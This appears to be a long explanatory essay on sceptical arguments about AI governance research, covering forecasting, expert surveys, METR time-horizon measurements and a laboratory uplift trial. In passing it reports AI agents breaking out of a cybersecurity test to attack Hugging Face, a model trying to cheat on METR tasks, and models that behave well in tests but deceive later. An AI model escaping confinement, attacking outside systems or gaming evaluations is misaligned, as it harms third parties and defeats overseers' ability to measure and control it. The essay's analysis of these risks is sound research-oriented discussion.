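# Why sceptics doubt the importance of AI governance research, and how to answer them

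## What the sceptics claim and what AI governance research does

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, standards and company practices that shape how firms build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Lawyers, economists, political scientists and computer scientists do this work in universities, think tanks, government bodies and AI companies. Some of it deals with software that hospitals, insurers and courts already use. Some deals with frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and with catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting breakdown of institutions, up to and including human extinction. Sceptics doubt that the work matters, for reasons that sometimes conflict.

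### What the researchers produce

Most of the output takes one of four forms: risk assessments, draft rules, audit methods and designs for institutions.

In a risk assessment, researchers trace how a harm could come about and judge how likely or how bad it would be. In a much-discussed 2025 study, RAND Corporation researchers tried to falsify scenarios in which AI causes human extinction. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a hostile Breakthrough Journal essay whose title uses the slang for a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, reports the results. The researchers ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads to kill everybody, though it has enough to kill hundreds of millions, perhaps billions. They found geoengineering plausible because an AI system might manage to produce extremely potent greenhouse gases on a vast scale without anyone noticing.

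A draft rule is a proposal that a legislature or agency could take up, such as a requirement that AI developers report adverse events, as makers of medicines already do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, recommend such reporting in their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also favour an institutional design called polycentricity, which has several regulators, ideally in competition, rather than one in charge of everything.

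The same essay illustrates the purpose of audit methods with a sepsis prediction tool built by Epic, a supplier of hospital software. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing it had been drawing on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Audit methods are meant to catch such errors before they harm patients, for instance by testing the tool with only the information a doctor would have when the tool makes its prediction.

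Three of these four examples come from Narayanan and Kapoor, who agree with the sceptics about catastrophic risk, so it is evidently possible to doubt the dangers without doubting the research.

### Five objections

Someone who calls AI governance research unimportant may have any of these in mind:

1. The risks are overstated.
2. The risks are real but distant, so work on them is premature.
3. Early rules do more harm than good.
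4. Attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms, or serves the companies that build AI.
5. The research does not influence decisions.

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, thinks the risks of AI are overstated because defence keeps up with attack. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reconstruct his reasoning from a podcast interview. By their account, he argues that technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures, and that knowledge of AI spreads through the industry too fast for anyone to hold a decisive lead. He also argues that a person's own AI assistant will screen out manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter screens out junk mail.

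Narayanan and Kapoor are more guarded. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and does enormous damage, the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that we do not know whether the true value of the risk is zero, and that further research could tell us. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would strike the earth at about 2%. That figure reflected imprecise measurement, since the asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more observation settled which. A 10% estimate for nuclear war within a decade is not speculative in this sense, because no observation made now can reveal how the decade will unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero because of how organisations adopt technology. A robot that stole paperclips because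 someone had told it to fetch them quickly would be taken out of use long before anyone put it in charge of anything important.

This works well against systems that fail openly, but a system that behaved well in tests and misbehaved later would pass every such gate. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models already show some deception, but they answer that detecting it is an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals. They may be right, but their answer depends on future engineering. If "speculative" means that research could settle the matter, that is a reason to fund the research.

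Much the same is true of the demand that extraordinary claims come with extraordinary evidence. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues well that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, yet almost any sacrifice looks tolerable once extinction enters the calculation. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, so the conclusion depends on how the one-in-a-thousand figure was reached. The article's model of good conduct is the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it could not. The Trinity test went ahead three years later. But those physicists were doing a risk assessment of a far-fetched hypothesis before the event.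 They also had a theory of nuclear reactions to calculate with, and nobody has an equivalent for AI.

An older version of the complaint that work on AI policy comes too early gives its reasons explicitly. In a 2018 exchange, Cato Unbound's *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives*, the AI practitioner Rachel Lomasky expected general intelligence to arrive some day, but so far off that nobody could tell what form it would take, let alone how it would affect government. She pointed to Eliza, a 1960s chatbot. In 1966 a medical journal predicted a computer system that would handle several hundred psychiatric patients an hour, but fifty years later, she wrote, the apps that do something similar were little more than toys. She argued that even a correct picture of future AI would not reveal its consequences, so rational plans had to wait until people had seen how it affected society. In the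 same exchange, the legal scholar Ryan Calo thought the questions a genuine AI might pose were at least a century away, and asked for attention to the decisions that algorithms were already making.

By late 2026 the distance has shrunk considerably. In *AI #195*, a November 2026 newsletter, Zvi lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon among the newest models, and thinks that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also might not. Developers now run such models as agents, which carry out long chains of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. None of this shows that general intelligence has arrived, even by Lomasky's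 modest standard of decisions as good as the average voter's. But it removes her main reason for postponement, because the effects she wanted to observe first can now be observed. Her other reason, that nobody can foresee the consequences of a disruptive technology, is as strong as it was in 2018.

Economists who oppose early rules rely on that second ground. In July 2026 a group including sixteen Nobel laureates released a statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warned of an economic transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution replied on X that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). His general rule, as paraphrased in Sooran's *Cochrane’s Law*, is that governments should not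 regulate AI until they have experience of what it does and what harm it causes. According to Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report*, Cochrane sees AI as the latest successor to the printing press, the steamship and the telegraph, all of which disrupted work and then raised output. In *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith says the statement relies on the politician's fallacy, which treats the need for some action as an argument for whatever action is proposed.

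Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would concentrate power in a few hands and so worsen the dangers of an AI that is merely a powerful tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation at least had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle, in a way no measurement of risk can answer, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

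Cochrane objects to more than regulation, and here his argument begins to weaken. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints the conclusion of an earlier essay in which he cites a passage by the economist Daron Acemoglu as an example of the thinking he opposes. In that passage, Acemoglu asks for "greater attention" to how disruptive innovation could affect social and civic institutions, which is not a call for rules. The July statement invited the same confusion between study and regulation by asking people both to "act now to understand" AI and to steer it. The host of Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, a podcast with Cochrane as guest, sensibly asks separately whether anyone is failing to study AI enough and whether politicians can steer a technology without suppressing innovation or protecting the largest firms. Someone who doubts that politicians can do this may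 still want the research.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science by a large international group of experts, calls the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late the "evidence dilemma". Cochrane chooses to wait, which is the better course if mistakes with AI are recoverable and bad rules are hard to repeal, and a poor one if the reverse is true.

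Critics from AI ethics start from the harms that people suffer now. Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow at Tech Policy Press, describes himself as someone who looks at what systems can do and how people apply them. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), he compares a conference on artificial general intelligence to a service in somebody else's church. Narayanan and Kapoor list entrenched discrimination, worsening labour conditions, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press as problems that people focused on such intelligence may overlook. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal also complain of diverted attention, but they worry about criminals and governments that misuse AI. The label "present harms" therefore covers different concerns, and two people who both want less talk of extinction may disagree about what should replace it.

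A separate charge is that alarm serves the companies. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames the July panic on a willingness to accept uncritically the industry's stories about how powerful its products are. He argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server, which he does not consider "hacking". If he is right, a leading company failed to confine its own system, which is the sort of failure that outside auditors exist to catch. A company's interest in a claim does not make the claim false, but it does weaken evidence that only the company can produce. That is an argument for researchers whom the company does not employ.

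The remaining complaint is that nobody in power listens. None of the writers above makes this their main argument, though some supply premises for it. In Schlott's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, the AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni fears that politicians will use AI as a hobby horse to win elections, and contrasts good solutions with popular ones. Koçak and colleagues warn that where people do not understand what a dispute is about, policy follows swings of attention more than new information. Together, these points make a serious case that a careful report changes nothing if votes and headlines decide policy. One reply is to point to events where politicians engage with the research. In August 2026, for example, Representative Suhas Subramanyam gave the keynote on failures to contain AI agents at an event held by the Institute for Law & AI and a Washington think tank (LawAI,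 2026). His presence is evidence of access, but evidence of influence would have to show that he or somebody else later decided differently.

### Holding some and rejecting others

Many people hold one of these views and reject a closely related one. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build a superintelligence but grants that the attempt can do damage. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, agrees with a remark that OpenAI's report on the July attack reads like marketing, but in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* he calls the attack a wake-up call and proposes slowing down. Etzioni is very afraid of what legislators might do, yet he agreed with his pessimistic opponent Max Tegmark that governments should regulate AI. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes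 AI safety from AI doom.

Some of the objections conflict with each other. If the research never reaches decision-makers, it can hardly have pushed them into harmful rules, and companies would gain little from capturing it. A sceptic can reply that decision-makers pick up the researchers' alarm without their findings. That is possible, but it is a claim about how governments take in information, and it needs its own evidence.

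### Three claims and the evidence for each

Part of the trouble is deep uncertainty, which means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model of how things work, or the value of the outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI policy has all three problems. Insurers can price car accidents from a record of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but we have neither a useful record nor a precise model for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates vary by orders of magnitude. Nobody even knows whether some policies would help or harm. People also disagree widely about how bad extinction would be, depending on whether they count all the future lives it would prevent.

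More data will help with only some of these disagreements. Koçak and colleagues used a set of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and value judgements. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments from different speakers. On existential risk, 82% of 9,182 pairs flatly contradicted each other, against about 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. The speakers seldom disagreed about present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable and accept the same account of current technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Disagreements about AI companions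 were far more about values and what counts as real human connection. One podcast is a narrow sample, and the method records the reasons people give, which may not be their real ones. Still, the finding explains why a new test result so rarely ends an argument, since test results are present facts, which the speakers seldom dispute.

A claim about risk concerns what AI systems can do, how they could cause harm and how likely that harm is. Tests of models, records of incidents and forecasts are all relevant evidence, though each has its own weaknesses. A claim about regulation compares the world with a given rule to the world without it, including the rule's drawbacks. Even with proof that a model could help someone build a weapon, a legislator would not know whether a licence requirement would stop that person. To judge that, the legislator would need the record of earlier rules and of how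 firms responded to them. Likewise, a rule's failure is not evidence that the danger was imaginary.

A claim about research needs a different test, which is whether anybody learned something from the work and made a better choice as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the catastrophic risks and reject the drastic rules, but they still want more money for research on AI's risks and benefits, with more of it spent on studying how people use and misuse these systems. Cochrane's advice to wait for experience also creates work, because somebody has to collect that experience and recognise when waiting has become a mistake.

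## Forecasts and expert surveys

The public often hears claims about AI risk as a single number. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Sceptics think the second remark is reason to dismiss the first. They argue that if the experts are guessing, governments should not act on the guess, and researchers who start from it have no basis for their work.

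### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction by AI well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom because of it. They don't object to forecasting in general.

Forecasters can justify a probability by counting how often something happened in similar cases, which they call a reference class. The estimate is reliable only if those cases closely resemble the one being forecast. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, and that none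 of these cases helps us estimate either.

A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as size grows, so they can extrapolate. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a family of models that assume a general AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a well-known one, and some of its predictions can now be checked. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, she predicted company spending and the price of computation fairly closely, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the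 true figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of an easy task. Her model therefore made progress look too slow. Models of this kind also do not address loss of control.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other about existential risks, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI before 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting geopolitical questions, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures very close to zero.

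Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record cannot tell us whose forecasts of rare events to believe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. He therefore overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. His scores are barely worse, because few questions have a true probability below 1% and he loses very little on each. They calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better under a logarithmic rule (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened). It would take about a trillion under the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome).

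These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Narayanan and Kapoor have the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects the gap between their scores far more than skill does. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a similar calculation for the logarithmic rule shows that about a hundred thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart. If every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Scoring can therefore, in principle, detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. But nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble extinction by AI, so the objection still holds in a weaker form.

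Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of the risk tend to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom.

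Much of the argument depends on that choice about the burden of proof. Without it, if nobody can defend an estimate of 10%, nobody can defend one in a million either. As a reader commented under the essay, it also becomes hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Another reader pointed out that AI has no clear baseline without precautions, since making a system do what its user wants is part of making a product. Somebody who says 2% may therefore think the danger is small, or may think it is large but expect people to deal with it. These problems give legislators good reason not to base a ban on a percentage, but they are no reason to stop the research.

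### What the surveys asked

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its latest survey, it wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the general question about how likely the worst outcomes are, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

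In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers should include outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future.

Survey results also depend on who replies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked nearly the same question before the event began, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. Two more years of progress and small changes to the question may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to spend an evening on the subject are plainly not typical. AI Impacts has a much better sample, though nine in ten of the people it invited did not answer. AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies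 publish less than they used to. This counts against the charge that alarm about AI is a marketing device, since the worry is common among researchers who have no frontier model to sell.

Wording affects the dates even more than the probabilities. When AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Slow adoption cannot explain the difference, because both questions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. The gap was larger in the 2023 round, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts is unsure why the answers differ so much, and the conclusion of anyone who quotes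 only one of them depends largely on which one they choose.

Sceptics often say that general AI is always twenty years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls this moving-horizon bias and describes a tendency to place the event 15 to 25 years ahead whenever the forecast is made, although the evidence comes from a small dataset. The AI Impacts survey series does not fit the pattern well. In 2016 its respondents expected machines that could do every task in 45 years, and by 2024 they expected them in 18, so the expected date has moved earlier.

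Some alarming survey figures depend on a low threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But the study counted a loss of more than 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The result is some evidence of which risks experts would put first, but it provides very little evidence about extinction.

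In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports an April and May 2026 survey of its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, under which a commercial system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

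The 2050 date assumes that the panel eventually agrees, so it does not mean a 50% chance by 2050. If we treat the medians as one person's opinion, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in about 2057 if we draw a straight line between the dates given. A looser definition of general intelligence changes the answer much more. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews, which defined general intelligence as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. On that definition, 22.3% said it already existed.

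### Predictions that have come due

Sceptics point to missed predictions by people who run AI companies. *2025 in AI predictions* grades several predictions by people in the field. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The paper rates this "mostly false", but adds that AI systems are too uneven for an easy judgement. Victor Taelin wrongly predicted that his company, HOC, would have general intelligence by the end of 2025, which he defined as proving theorems as competently as he could, and he offered to bet up to 100k on it. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, but his forecast left a 40% chance of that. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion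 dollars will appear "pretty soon", which can't be proved wrong because it has no date. The clear misses concern the arrival of general intelligence. But people who sell AI have reasons to promise it early, so their record is weak evidence about forecasters who don't sell it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel to forecast the best score any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, already matching the 2030 forecast. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five where the experts had expected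 about two by the end of 2026. This result alone would be weak evidence, but the institute had already found experts and superforecasters too cautious on three other benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a larger set of predictions that 421 people made about 2025. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, so one might expect them to have overestimated progress.

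| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16bn | $30.4bn |
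| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They erred most on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, and on public worry, which they overestimated roughly threefold. Revenue is at best a rough guide to what firms gain from AI, and Epoch AI concludes that forecasters need better data on effects outside the laboratory.

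*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Its authors included many checkable figures, and early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025. They compared the pace of progress on each measure with the scenario's, and estimated that overall, events had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the fifteen predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the authors trust this average less. At 65% of the scenario's pace, a development that it places a year ahead would take about eighteen months.

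Sceptics can fairly say that the scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred, and its authors lengthened their own timelines during 2025. They shortened them slightly in the summer of 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Some of the misses were small. The scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, and *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% at the end of September. In a comment at Second Thoughts, someone who evidently took part in the grading says that revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. Uplift, or how much AI speeds up the developers' own work, scored low, mostly because the graders had lowered their estimate of its absolute level.

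Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction in their 2025 essay on AI as normal technology, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected top human forecasters to stay ahead for another 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By October 2025 models had overtaken the median member of the public but still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest, a bot came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who answered most of the questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About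 ForecastBench* (2026) disputes claims that AI will soon overtake superforecasters, though Good Judgment has an interest because it sells superforecasters' work. The prediction still held in spring 2026, though the bot in that contest ran on a 2025 model.

### METR's time horizons

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In the form that METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives, slightly rearranged, the model's chance of success on a task that takes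 a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR estimates h and β separately for each model. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The two horizons can differ greatly. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%.

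When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure, they found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If growth of this kind continues, the horizon after t days is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks, puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of February 2025, at 60 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. The same revision gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over 346 days, these rates produce 1.8, 2.6 and 3.9 doublings, and so predict about 3.4, 6.2 and 14.8 hours. METR measured 11 hours and 59 minutes, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 97 days.

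The comparison unfairly favours the 89-day rate, because METR calculated it in January 2026 from data that already covered most of those 346 days, including several models released in that time. Somebody making the forecast in March 2025 would have had only the seven-month rate and would have predicted less than a third of what METR later measured, although Ziegler and colleagues did mention that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the 60-minute figure and the three doubling times do not.

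The measurements are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which rules out only the slowest of the three predictions. If METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, the result falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes, much closer to the 131-day prediction, and nearly all of that drop comes from five tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The starting value is also imprecise. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives an interval of 32 to 106 minutes, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its estimate was near one hour because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

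METR trusts its later measurements even less. It has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and professionals have timed five of the 31 that should take a person eight hours or more. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to cheat on some tasks. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

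This limits what we can learn from forecasts about horizons. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth the experts expected for the year had happened before the survey closed. But by early October METR had logged no further update. If the experts turn out to be right, it may be because METR ran out of suitable tasks.

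A related forecast was clearly too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) studies what models can do without writing out their intermediate reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team had predicted time horizons above 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimate that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but warn that this is rough because Astra can do nearly all of their tasks.

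The trend holds despite these problems. METR estimates that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes, so the horizon grew roughly two-hundredfold in three years. Even if the estimate at either end were off by a factor of five, most of that growth would remain. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), does not know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but he stands by the long-run trend.

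He is also wary of how people use it. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and a 50% success rate is useless for work that has to be right nearly every time. The data also don't establish how growth will continue. In the *AI 2027* team's model, changing one assumption about how quickly further doublings become easier can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

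### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions that resolve early and see what they believe about other topics. That would get around Narayanan and Kapoor's objection if forecasting skill carried over from one topic to another. They accept that it may carry over from one capability milestone to the next, but doubt that it extends to extinction, because people have no track record of forecasting anything like it.

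Epoch AI's results give this doubt some support. Three quarters of the 421 participants gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and as a group they predicted benchmarks well. But those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so a year of results did not show which group was right even about timing, which is a much easier question than catastrophe.

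Some of their questions were more directly about danger. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did so. One event cannot refute a 30% forecast, but many participants had reasoned that models would not give non-experts meaningful help in making such weapons, and Epoch AI concluded that they were wrong. The outcome is a company's judgement of its own product, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, researchers can ask more questions of this kind, about incidents or measured uplift, and score the answers within a year or two.

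They cannot do the same for the probability of extinction. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, that will be compatible with estimates of both 0.01% and 10%. Capability forecasts have been both too early and too late, so governments that plan around them need to allow for progress that comes sooner or later than expected. Governments also need a way to make decisions about catastrophic risk that does not depend on an agreed probability.

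## Controlled experiments on dangerous capabilities

Experiments avoid some of the problems with forecasts because researchers measure what models and their users can do now, under conditions the researchers choose. Sceptics object that these conditions leave out the hard part of causing harm. A test of virology questions doesn't measure laboratory skill, and a simulated network has no security team to cut the model off. Sceptics argue that the alarming results disappear when researchers put the hard part back. The best evidence for this is a trial in which novices worked in a real laboratory.

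### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 people to use the internet together with language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that used harmless materials to model the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to work out which materials to ask for. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

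The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

This trial is a better test than most. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or were short, and the written benchmarks on which models beat experts involve no laboratory work. Errors by the models may help explain why their high benchmark scores did not carry over. On the task that involved genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the last, people with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access grew more confident that the models would have helped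 them.

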